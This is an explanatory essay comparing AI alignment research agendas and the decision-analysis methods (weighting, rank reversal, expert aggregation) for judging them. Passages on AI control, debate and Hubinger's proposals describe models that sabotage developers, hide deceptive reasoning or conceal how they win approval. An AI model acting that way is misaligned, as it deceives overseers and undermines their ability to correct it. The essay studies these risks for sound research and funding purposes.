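# Comparing AI alignment research agendas with structured expert judgment

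## Alignment agendas and the criteria for judging them

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Researchers have not agreed on a method that would work for systems much more capable than people, so they pursue many at once. An alignment agenda is a set of projects, often spread over several organisations, that share a method or aim. Funders divide money among agendas, and researchers commit years to one, before anyone knows which will work. Their main evidence is expert opinion, and experts disagree. A separate literature, most of it from outside AI, studies how to collect and combine such opinions well.

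The edges of an agenda are loose. Arb Research (2025), in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, sorted about 800 links to papers, posts and organisations into roughly 70 agendas. What holds an agenda together, according to the review's *Methodology* page, may be similar methods, similar aims, or just a circle of people who work together, and the same paper can fall under several. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found invented paper titles in one of them, so the review is better for finding out what exists than for judging it. Four agendas active in 2025 and 2026 give an idea of the range:

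- AI control starts from the assumption that an early powerful system may be working against its developers. Researchers design protocols that get useful work out of it anyway and catch attempts at sabotage.
- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations. Some want to reverse-engineer the whole; those who pursue *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) settle for lighter tools that might, for example, detect a hidden goal.
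- In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. The bet is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
- Automated alignment research hands the research itself to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The people could not revise their ideas after a first result, though, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

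### Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) was an early attempt to judge alignment proposals side by side. Each proposal was a design for a complete system, specifying how to train an advanced AI and how to check the result. Evan Hubinger, then at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the same four questions about each one.

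1. Outer alignment: if a model really did optimise the objective that its developers train it on, would people like that model?
2. Inner alignment: will training in fact produce a model that pursues this objective?
3. Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the training procedure without throwing the lead away?
4. Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

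The second question is the least intuitive. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger used the example of a model that learns to solve mazes. The model reliably reaches the end of its training mazes. Its goal may be to reach the end, but it could also have learned any other goal that coincides with the end in those mazes, and the difference would show only in new ones.

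Seven of the 11 proposals have the same form because they all address the problem that people cannot directly grade work too hard for them to understand. For outer alignment, the model helps the human who supplies its training signal, in repeated rounds, so that the human becomes a stronger overseer as the model improves. For inner alignment, Hubinger added a separate technique, usually "relaxed adversarial training", in which the assisted human estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training pushes that estimate down.

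| Proposal | Source of the training signal | Guard against a model with other aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitative amplification (two versions) | Imitating a human who consults the model | Periodic inspection, or relaxed adversarial training |
| Approval-based amplification | Approval from such a human | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward learned from such a human's feedback | Relaxed adversarial training |
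| Debate | Winning arguments before a human judge | Debaters inspect each other |
| Amplification combined with reinforcement learning (two versions) | Imitation plus success, or prediction, in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | An environment that rewards cooperation and honesty | Human inspection before deployment |
| Narrow reward modelling | Human feedback on one kind of task | Human inspection during training |
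| Microscope AI | Predicting data | Inspectors halt if the model optimises for anything |
| STEM AI | Science and mathematics problems only | Inspectors check that it considers nothing else |

Nearly every safeguard in the right-hand column relies on tools for seeing what goes on inside a model. If those tools don't work well enough, most of the proposals would fail together, so ratings of all 11 would provide much less than 11 independent pieces of information.

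### Debate under the four criteria

Debate's outer alignment depends on whether honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. The first debater chooses which position to defend, and after enough training it will choose the one most likely to win. If that is the true position, users can get true answers just by asking the first debater which position it would defend. Hubinger called it "a very open question" whether the true position is the most likely to win. A more complicated argument may be harder to defend even if it is true. Cross-examination, where a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, might help.

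To address inner alignment, the debaters get tools to inspect each other's internals and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. Hubinger saw two difficulties with this. One is that the second debater must argue for a position it does not believe, so banning all deception would rule out debate itself. The other is that debaters seem to need deceptive models to practise on in order to learn to catch them, and developers are trying not to create such models.

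Debate's training competitiveness looks fair. Debate uses self-play on a zero-sum game, the approach that had already produced programs that mastered Go. Unlike Go, debate needs a human to judge who won, which limits how much data the developers can collect. They could train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts, but this would raise new safety concerns.

Hubinger cited a theorem when judging performance. With cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long even to check. The comparable results for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach only NP, where solutions can be checked quickly. Hubinger added that the practical difference may be very small, because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

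Hubinger gave no numerical scores, here or in his other 40 judgments, though someone who wanted them could read this as "unknown, poor, fair, good". He didn't rank the proposals either, and chose their order for ease of teaching. In most cases, he judged that a proposal satisfies a criterion if some further claim turns out to be true. A score would hide both that condition and the rater's guess at how likely it is.

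### Where the criteria overlap and what they omit

The four verdicts also cannot simply be added up, because how much a bad mark on one criterion matters depends on the mark on another. In microscope AI, people train a model purely to predict data, study its internals and act on what they learn. Hubinger thought it probably fails outer alignment, because a perfect predictor might contain something that optimises for goals of its own. But its inner alignment technique is to look for any optimisation and stop if some appears. The outer alignment failure never matters if that technique works, but may matter a great deal if it doesn't. The criteria depend on each other in the same way for STEM AI.

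Competitiveness is also hard to separate from alignment. Under approval-based amplification, a model may learn to hide how it wins approval. This makes the model less safe and also harder to train, because the overseer struggles to become confident that it is safe. Under recursive reward modelling, the capacity to consider ideas that no human would produce both improves performance and adds danger.

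Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, rejected the split between outer and inner alignment in his essay *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). The strategy behind the split is to capture what people want in a training objective, train the AI on that objective, and get it to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each of these steps contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, an agenda that uses a different strategy could score badly on both outer and inner alignment and still be sound.

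Hubinger was not writing for funders, and his list leaves out several things a funder would want to know. He did not estimate any proposal's probability of success. Training competitiveness covers the cost of building the eventual system, but not the cost of the research that leads to it. No criterion covers how soon results would arrive, what an extra dollar would change, or the risk that the research speeds up AI capabilities. Hubinger does raise that risk for STEM AI, whose inventions could make other advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align, but he had to discuss it under performance competitiveness.

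### Three questions behind one rating

A rater might give an agenda a low score because they expect the proposal to fail, think the problem it addresses is minor, or believe that the next grant to it would achieve little. A rater can hold one of these opinions without the others, and readers cannot tell which from a single score.

Hubinger's criteria are for judging only whether a proposal would work. Experts tend to be pessimistic about this. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Research can still be worth funding despite such odds. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, describes its research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, but hopes that one will succeed.

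Judging whether a field matters requires setting aside its chance of success. The Arb team's *Orthodox Problems* list (2025) does this by recording which core problems each agenda would affect *if* it succeeded. It connects 24 agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values, and six with the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. Both problems may be vital, and the counts alone do not settle where more money should go.

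The value of another grant depends on who else is funding the work, who is free to do it, and what the result would change. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, who was hiring at the time, told Reed (2026) in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits, because so many people already do similar work at the companies. He added that it would probably be bad if all of them left. His reasoning implies that the work is valuable but that one more person doing it adds much less. Consistent with this, OpenAI considers companies well placed for research that needs frontier models and heavy computation, while independent researchers can explore new directions.

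Resolution points out that debate is useless if the game's safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training never reaches them. A funder who thinks debate is unlikely to work could still sensibly pay for a study of whether training reaches those outcomes, since a clear negative result would free people and money for other work. Expert surveys on an agenda's importance and tractability do not directly cover whether such a study is worth funding.

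### Why alignment is a case of deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how to value them. An insurer pricing fire cover faces ordinary uncertainty, because it can estimate the odds from long records. People choosing among alignment agendas have very few such records.

Few of the outcomes that would show which agendas work are known yet. Irving described the AI companies' plans to Reed as a mixture of character training (shaping a model's general dispositions), scalable oversight (methods such as debate that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves) and heavy monitoring. He thinks the mixture could work, but he objects that all the evidence comes from models short of superintelligence, and he expects behaviour to change somewhere on the way there.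 Smaller questions can be answered sooner. Chen and colleagues could tell within hours whether a method reduced sycophancy because a benchmark existed, which is partly why they chose such failures over scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. Conceptual research is tested mainly by people thinking about it, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* rates this as a comparatively weak test.

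Experts also disagree about threat models, the accounts of how things would go wrong. In early 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, put the chance of catastrophe at 5–10% from pre-training alone, 10–15% from training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger lowered the first estimate to 1–5% and still considered the last threat the most worrying. At a debate in August 2026, written up in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. An agenda aimed at long-task training looks essential on Hubinger's estimates, but if Yudkowsky is right, it may hardly matter which agenda is funded.

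The agendas that experts are asked to rate also keep changing. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the Arb review, Gavin wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Two years later the reviewers were splitting and merging agendas while they worked, and they kept a "graveyard" for inactive ones. Hubinger wrote his list when GPT-2 was his example of a successful predictive model. Debate and amplification survive as kinds of scalable oversight, but much current work tests, monitors or steers existing language models rather than offering a design for a whole system. Hubinger's criteria have changed too. In 2025 he described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure models do not generalise in misaligned ways. Two experts who rate "inner alignment"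 may therefore be rating different things if one has the 2020 definition in mind and the other the 2025 description.

### Two families of methods

Structured expert judgment means collecting and combining expert estimates by a fixed, documented procedure. The organisers choose the experts, write questions precise enough to have answers, ask for probabilities or ranges instead of adjectives, and decide in advance how to combine the replies. They may weight every expert equally, or give more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. They may also let the experts see one another's reasons anonymously and answer again. Hubinger's paper presents his own judgments, on which ten colleagues had commented, and used none of these procedures. He warned that the proposals' own advocates might not endorse the versions he assessed.

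Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores by explicit weights or rules. The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(a),$$

where $v_i(a)$ is option $a$'s score on criterion $i$, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Each weight should reflect how much it matters to move from the worst level to the best on that criterion. The sum is a compensatory rule: a high score in one place makes up for a low score in another.

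Hubinger's own remarks give a reason to be careful with a weighted sum of the criteria. He wrote that doing nothing is perfectly safe but just as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal, because it leaves the world where it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing nothing scores 1 on both alignment criteria and 0 on both competitiveness criteria, a reckless proposal scores the reverse, and a middling one scores 0.45 on all four. If the alignment criteria together have weight $w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so whatever the weights, the middling proposal scores below an option that Hubinger would reject. Ranking the options by their worst scores puts the middling proposal first.

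## Criteria weights in theory and in experiments

A funder who scores agendas on several criteria still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and that decision can settle the winner. Take three invented agendas with scores from 0 to 100, where competitiveness is for now a single criterion:

| Agenda | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Competitiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 30 | 70 |
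| B | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 10 |

With three equal weights, the weighted sum (also called the additive model) puts C first with 61.7, just ahead of A and B. Other ways of combining the same scores look about as reasonable, and each agenda comes first under at least one of them:

| Way of combining the scores | A | B | C | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights on the three criteria | 60.0 | 58.3 | 61.7 | C |
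| Equal weights, with competitiveness split into two criteria | 62.5 | 56.3 | 48.8 | A |
| Multiplying the scores as if they were independent chances of success | 0.168 | 0.188 | 0.077 | B |
| Equal weights, each criterion rescaled from the worst agenda (0) to the best (100) | 58.3 | 49.5 | 66.7 | C |
| The same rescaling after agenda D joins the list | 71.4 | 67.8 | 66.7 | A |

D scores 10, 10 and 40, so it is worse than A and B on every criterion. Adding it to the comparison still moves C from first place to last among the original three.

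### What a weight measures

*Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes weights as exchange rates between criteria. With equal weights, one point on inner alignment offsets one point on competitiveness. C trails A by 60 points on competitiveness but leads by 10 on outer alignment and 55 on inner alignment, so C wins by five points in total. This lead is fragile, because A overtakes C if the weight on competitiveness rises from 33% to just over 35% and the two alignment criteria split the rest equally.

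A weight makes sense only if people know the size of the units it applies to. On one competitiveness scale, 0 might mean that training costs ten times as much as with a rival's method, and 100 that it costs the same. On another, 0 might mean that it costs only 10% more. The second scale covers a difference that hardly matters, so it should get a small weight even from someone who cares a lot about cost. The question "How important is competitiveness?" therefore has no definite answer until somebody fixes the two ends of the scale.

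*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a trade-off as the specific gain on one objective that makes up for a specific loss on another. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who may sincerely call salary the most important goal and still refuse an otherwise worse job that pays ten Finnish marks more. Morton and Fasolo regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them.

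Swing weighting asks raters to compare the criteria over their full ranges, from worst level to best. The analyst describes an imaginary agenda at the worst level on every criterion and asks which single criterion the rater would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the rater scores the other swings relative to it. If inner alignment gets 100, outer alignment 60 and competitiveness 40, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the related trade-off procedure, the rater looks for two agendas that are equally good. If a rater is indifferent between gaining 60 points on inner alignment and gaining 100 points on competitiveness, the implied weight on competitiveness is 0.6 times the weight on inner alignment.

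The additive model also needs the criteria to be preferentially independent, which means that a rater's preference between two agendas that differ on some criteria does not depend on the levels they share on the others. Alignment criteria can easily fail this test. Suppose two agendas have the same outer and inner alignment scores, but one is more competitive. If both score 90 on inner alignment, most raters would prefer the more competitive one. If both score 5, that agenda would produce a more capable system with the wrong goals, and a sensible rater may prefer the other. No set of weights can represent both preferences, because extra competitiveness adds the same amount to the total in each case. Pöyhönen observes that preferential independence often fails in practice and that analysts usually don't check for it. An analyst can check by asking raters to make the same comparison twice,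 first with the shared criterion high and then with it low.

### People adjust their weights too little

Adding D causes a reversal because the rater leaves the weights unchanged when the scales change. Without D, the agendas span 40 points on outer alignment, 55 on inner alignment and 60 on competitiveness. Adding D widens the first two ranges to 80 and 75 points. To keep the same exchange rates, the rater would have to change the weights from 1 : 1 : 1 to 2 : 1.36 : 1, and C would then stay first.

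Experiments suggest that people make only part of this adjustment. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and collected weights by two methods, and people adjusted too little with both. The error was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers derived the weights by regression. An index of range sensitivity runs from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

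The wording of the question makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports an index of 0.12 for direct importance weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights. A difference of this size could change the result in the invented case. A still leads narrowly if raters make 34% of the adjustment that D calls for, but C leads again if they make 62%.

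A weakness of the trade-off procedure is that the weights depend on which criterion the others are compared with. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people weighted three attributes of an apartment, using the most important attribute as the reference, the least important one, or both. Either reference alone distorted the weights significantly, and using both reduced the distortion.

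Perhaps people who ignore the stated range are thinking of a sensible range of their own. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) favoured this explanation after finding almost no sensitivity to range. Monat bases a remedy on it. He sets the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the decision maker can imagine, instead of the best and worst options on the list, and then asks simply how important each criterion is. In one of his examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale covers only that $200 difference, the cheapest car wins clearly, although it is no better than either of the others on any other criterion.

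Fixed scales solve the problem with D. On the original scale from 0 to 100, D gets a total of 20 and changes nothing. Plain importance questions are harder to defend, because von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the rest. It is safer to write down what 0 and 100 mean before anyone sees the list of agendas, and then ask for swing weights over those fixed ranges. The score gives an agenda's position on the scale and the weight gives the value of the whole scale, so this does not correct for range twice, contrary to what Monat suspects.

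### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

The same fault is behind a long dispute over the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular method that Thomas Saaty developed. Raters compare options in pairs on each criterion and state how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The original AHP turns these ratios into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion, then takes a weighted sum of each option's shares.

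In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of an existing option can change the order of the others. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, date the systematic study of rank reversal from that paper. The three invented agendas show the effect. Suppose a rater's comparisons match the scores exactly, so that A is 80/50 times as good as B on outer alignment, and so on. A's share of outer alignment is then 80/220. With equal weights, the totals are 0.353 for A, 0.336 for B and 0.311 for C. (A leads here, and not C, because the shares make a point of competitiveness worth 1.7 times a point of outer alignment.)

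If A is listed twice, each copy gets 0.251 and B gets 0.253, so B comes first. The copy raises the total on competitiveness by 54%, on outer alignment by 36% and on inner alignment by only 16%. All shares shrink, but they shrink most on the criteria where A is strong. Under this method, an editorial choice such as the Arb reviewers splitting an agenda could change which agenda comes first.

Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, replied that reversals are sometimes right. He borrowed the example of a woman who likes two hats equally, then learns that the shop has a second copy of one and buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. The example is persuasive, but Saaty's calculation for it includes a criterion called "rareness", on which the hats start out equal and the unique one becomes six times better once the copy appears.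 The woman's judgments of the hats have therefore changed, whereas no judgment changes in the case of agenda A. An ordinary additive model that included rareness would also reverse the ranking of the hats.

A funder may well have a reason like the woman's, since a second team doing the same work probably adds less than the first. The additive model can represent this through an explicit criterion or a rule about the whole portfolio. Letting the arithmetic produce this effect is risky, because its size then depends on column totals that nobody chose.

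Saaty also offers an "ideal" version of the method, which divides by the best score on each criterion instead of the total, and writes that it prevents rank reversal if the criteria weights stay fixed. It keeps A first when a second A or the weak D is added. Ranks can still reverse if a new agenda sets a new best score and the analyst updates the benchmark. If an agenda E with scores of 10, 10 and 100 is added, C moves from last place to first, while E comes last. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes the more general repair of linking the weights to the normalisation. If the total on competitiveness grows by 54%, the weight on competitiveness must also grow by 54% relative to the weight on a criterion whose total stays the same. Swing weights make the same correction when a criterion's range changes.

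### Splitting a criterion

Hubinger's list has separate criteria for training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. If each agenda's two scores are equal, four equal weights give competitiveness half of the total weight instead of a third, and C falls from first place to last. The funder may never have decided that competitiveness deserved half. In theory, the two criteria should split the weight that competitiveness had as a single criterion.

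Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people divide weight this way. Their subjects weighted three objectives, which the researchers broke down into three, four, five or six attributes. Subjects gave significantly more weight to the parts that were broken down in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgments of the options. Weber and colleagues think spelling out an attribute makes it easier to notice and remember.

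Pöyhönen objected that this and similar studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which may not match anyone's opinion. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) then found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, so an analyst can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from the weight of every detailed criterion. Warnings don't reliably prevent the bias either. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018), a review of the experiments, notes that it has appeared even among people instructed to avoid it.

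Another approach is to weight the broad objectives first and then divide each weight among its sub-objectives. This stops an objective from gaining weight automatically because it has many sub-objectives, but it can give each of those sub-objectives too little weight. Marttunen and colleagues collected weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions, most of which had used this approach. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they compared, the average sub-objective had more weight in the smallest branch than in the largest. People may have given the broad objectives similar weights without allowing for how much each one covered. Marttunen and colleagues cannot tell how many of these weights were mistaken, because the participants' true weights are unknown.

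A practical check for alignment criteria is to ask each rater for weights twice, once with competitiveness as a single criterion and once with it split into two, and then show the rater any difference. Pöyhönen recommends this kind of interactive questioning, though her evidence that it reduces bias comes from small groups.

### The pull towards equal weights

People often start by weighting all criteria equally and then adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) uses a model based on this assumption to estimate and correct the resulting weights. The assumption would also explain the splitting bias, because a criterion divided into several items gets more total weight when people start by weighting every item equally.

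Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, asked 146 university students to weight criteria for choosing a mode of public transport, and compared five methods. Swing weighting, point allocation and a simple rating technique called SMART biased the weights towards equality more than the AHP and the best-worst method did. Grouping the criteria under broader headings reduced this bias in all five methods. These results complicate the case for swing weighting, which handles the range of each criterion well. AHP questions usually leave out the range, so using the AHP to avoid equalizing bias risks producing weights that don't reflect it.

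Part of the difference between methods may come from the numbers that raters find natural. In SMART, raters start by giving the least important criterion 10 points. Pöyhönen found that they then tend to use multiples of ten, so someone might rate four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, raters start by giving the top criterion 100 points, and the same person might answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. After normalisation, the top criterion has 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second. Pöyhönen concludes that people's answers mostly convey the order of the criteria, while the model uses them as precise ratios.

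Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of equalising in real decisions. In 96 sets of weights on main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. But their test detects only people whose final weights are nearly equal. It would miss someone who started from an even split and moved only part of the way to their considered weights, such as a lowest of 0.05 and a highest of 0.70. Participants in real decisions do give objectives different weights, but the differences may still be too small.

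### When equal weights are good enough

If people's weights are this unreliable, one alternative is to weight all criteria equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In problems such as predicting students' later performance, adding up standardised predictors with equal weights did better than experts' overall judgments. On new cases, it often did as well as using weights fitted by regression, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the data they come from, which equal weights avoid.

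Some algebra shows when the choice of weights matters little. Suppose that three criteria have the same spread across agendas and that every pair of them has correlation $r$. The correlation between a total with weights $w_i$ and a total with equal weights is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{(1+2r)/3}{\,r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\,}}.$$

For three standardized criteria with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation between the weighted and equal-weight total scores is 0.96 if the correlation between each pair of criteria is $r = 0.5$, 0.85 if $r = 0$, and 0.52 if $r = -0.4$. Equal weights are therefore a good substitute when options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others.

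Criteria are unlikely to be positively correlated across the agendas that reach a funder's shortlist. Agendas that are worse on everything have already dropped out, and each of the rest has some advantage to trade against a weakness. Among A, B and C, the correlation between inner alignment and competitiveness is −0.86, and the correlations for the other two pairs of criteria are also negative. Real ratings may make equal weights look better than they should. Morton and Fasolo describe a bias in which people first decide whether an option is good or bad and then score every criterion to match, which produces positive correlations that the options themselves may not have.

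Dawes's argument also depends on having an outcome to predict. His predictors had a known direction (higher test scores go with better performance), and the outcomes were eventually observed. An alignment funder forecasting which agendas will produce useful results within three years is in a somewhat similar position, and could start with equal weights on standardised scores. But when weights express what the funder values, no later event will show whether a point of safety was worth two points of competitiveness, so prediction studies give no reason to weight the two equally.

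### Trying every weighting

A funder can also refuse to pick one set of weights and ask how often each agenda would win. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, a computer draws weights at random from all the sets that the decision maker considers possible. It records how often each option comes first and the average weights in the draws where it does. With only three criteria, the exact answers follow from the areas of regions in a triangle:

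| Agenda | Share of weightings that put it first | Average weights in those cases (outer, inner, competitiveness) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 39% | 0.32, 0.14, 0.54 |
| B | 14% | 0.09, 0.49, 0.42 |
| C | 47% | 0.42, 0.45, 0.14 |

The right-hand column is probably more useful than the shares because it shows what a funder would have to value to choose each agenda. C suits someone who puts little weight on competitiveness, and B suits someone who cares about inner alignment and competitiveness but hardly at all about outer alignment. The method can also draw the scores at random, which helps when experts disagree about them.

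The 47% figure for C assumes that all weightings are equally likely, so it is not the probability that C is the best agenda. That assumption also depends on the list of criteria. If competitiveness is split into two criteria with identical scores, drawing four random weights puts A first in 63% of cases, C in 19% and B in 17%. Random weights are therefore as sensitive to splitting a criterion as equal weights are. An analyst can restrict the draws to weights that fit judgments raters feel sure of, for example that the swing in inner alignment matters more than the swing in competitiveness.

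### Criteria that must all be met

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset a low score on another, so C leads under equal weights despite scoring 10 on competitiveness. But suppose an agenda helps only if its objective is right, the trained system pursues that objective, and developers can use the agenda and stay competitive. Then C's good alignment scores cannot make up for its low competitiveness, and it is more appropriate to multiply the scores, provided that each is the probability of meeting its criterion. B then has a 19% chance of meeting all three criteria, A 17% and C 8%.

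Multiplying separate probabilities also assumes that they are independent, and Hubinger's criteria overlap too much for that. The remedy is to ask conditional questions:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(O)\,P(I \mid O)\,P(K \mid O, I),$$

where $O$, $I$ and $K$ stand for success on outer alignment, inner alignment and competitiveness. The rater estimates the chance of inner alignment assuming that outer alignment has worked, and then the chance of competitiveness assuming that both have.

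Even without such answers, the joint chance can never exceed the lowest of the three separate chances, so it is at most 10% for C, 30% for A and 50% for B. C's high total under equal weights therefore doesn't indicate a high chance of full success. B isn't necessarily the best, since strongly conflicting criteria could bring its joint chance close to zero.

Multiplying scores can still double count a criterion. If the two halves of competitiveness each get the original score, the product includes that score twice, and A moves ahead of B by 0.118 to 0.094. Counting it twice would be right only if the halves were separate requirements, each with that chance of being met.

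If the scores aren't probabilities, a funder can set a minimum for each criterion and use the weighted sum to compare the agendas that meet every minimum. The minimums need to be chosen as carefully as the weights, because a minimum of 40 leaves only B, while a minimum of 30 also admits A, which then wins on equal weights. Sums are still appropriate where partial success has value of its own, such as when an agenda never becomes competitive but produces inspection tools that others can use.

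### Multiplying ratings

Many rating forms ask for a number from 1 to 5 instead of a probability. These ratings are usually ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good. Suppose one agenda gets 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another gets 3 for both. If the two ratings are multiplied, the first agenda wins by 10 to 9. If the five levels are instead labeled 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, which keeps them in the same order, the second agenda wins by 16 to 12. The raters' judgments are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

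A risk matrix sorts hazards into bands by probability and severity and gives each combination of bands a rating. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. When probability and severity are negatively correlated, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

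Multiplying banded scores can also rank agendas in the wrong order. Suppose the form divides the chance of success and the benefit into five equal bands each, then multiplies the two band numbers. An agenda with a 39% chance of a benefit of 39 out of 100 falls into the second band on both and scores 4. An agenda with a 41% chance of a benefit of 21 falls into the third band and the second, and scores 6. The second agenda scores higher even though its expected benefit is only 8.6, compared with 15.2 for the first.

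Methods that don't multiply ratings can have the same problem. Mazurek and Calvo examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 possible features of a planned space station in pairs, marking only which of the two was more important. The analysts counted "more important" as 2 and fed the results into the AHP. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the weights for the first six features. Trash removal ranked above the room table with the value 2, but below it with any whole number from 4 to 7. The two features were very close, and an alternative formula based on geometric means gave them exactly equal weights. But the astronauts had never said how much more important one feature was than another, so the order depended on a number the analysts chose. Surveys that multiply experts' ratings of importance and tractability have the same problem unless the organisers tie each level of the scale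 to a definite quantity.

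## Combining the judgments of several experts

The organiser has to combine the experts' ratings into a result a funder can use, and averaging them often works well. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts a 1924 experiment in which the psychologist Kate Gordon had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged ranking reached 0.94, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. But different ways of averaging can put different agendas first, and none of them cancels an error that all the experts share.

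### Scores on different personal scales

Suppose five experts score three invented agendas from 0 to 100:

| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 95 | 20 | 30 |
| Expert 2 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Expert 3 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Expert 4 | 45 | 60 | 65 |
| Expert 5 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Mean | 64 | 41 | 46 |
| Median | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Rank points (2 for first place, 1 for second) | 4 | 4 | 7 |

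X has the highest mean, Y the highest median and Z the most rank points. Experts 1 and 2 spread their scores over at least 75 points, while the other three spread theirs over at most 20. The first two therefore influence the mean so much that X comes first, although a majority of the experts rank it last. The median doesn't depend on how far the extreme scores lie from the middle. Rank points depend only on each expert's ranking, and Z does well on them because no expert ranks it last.

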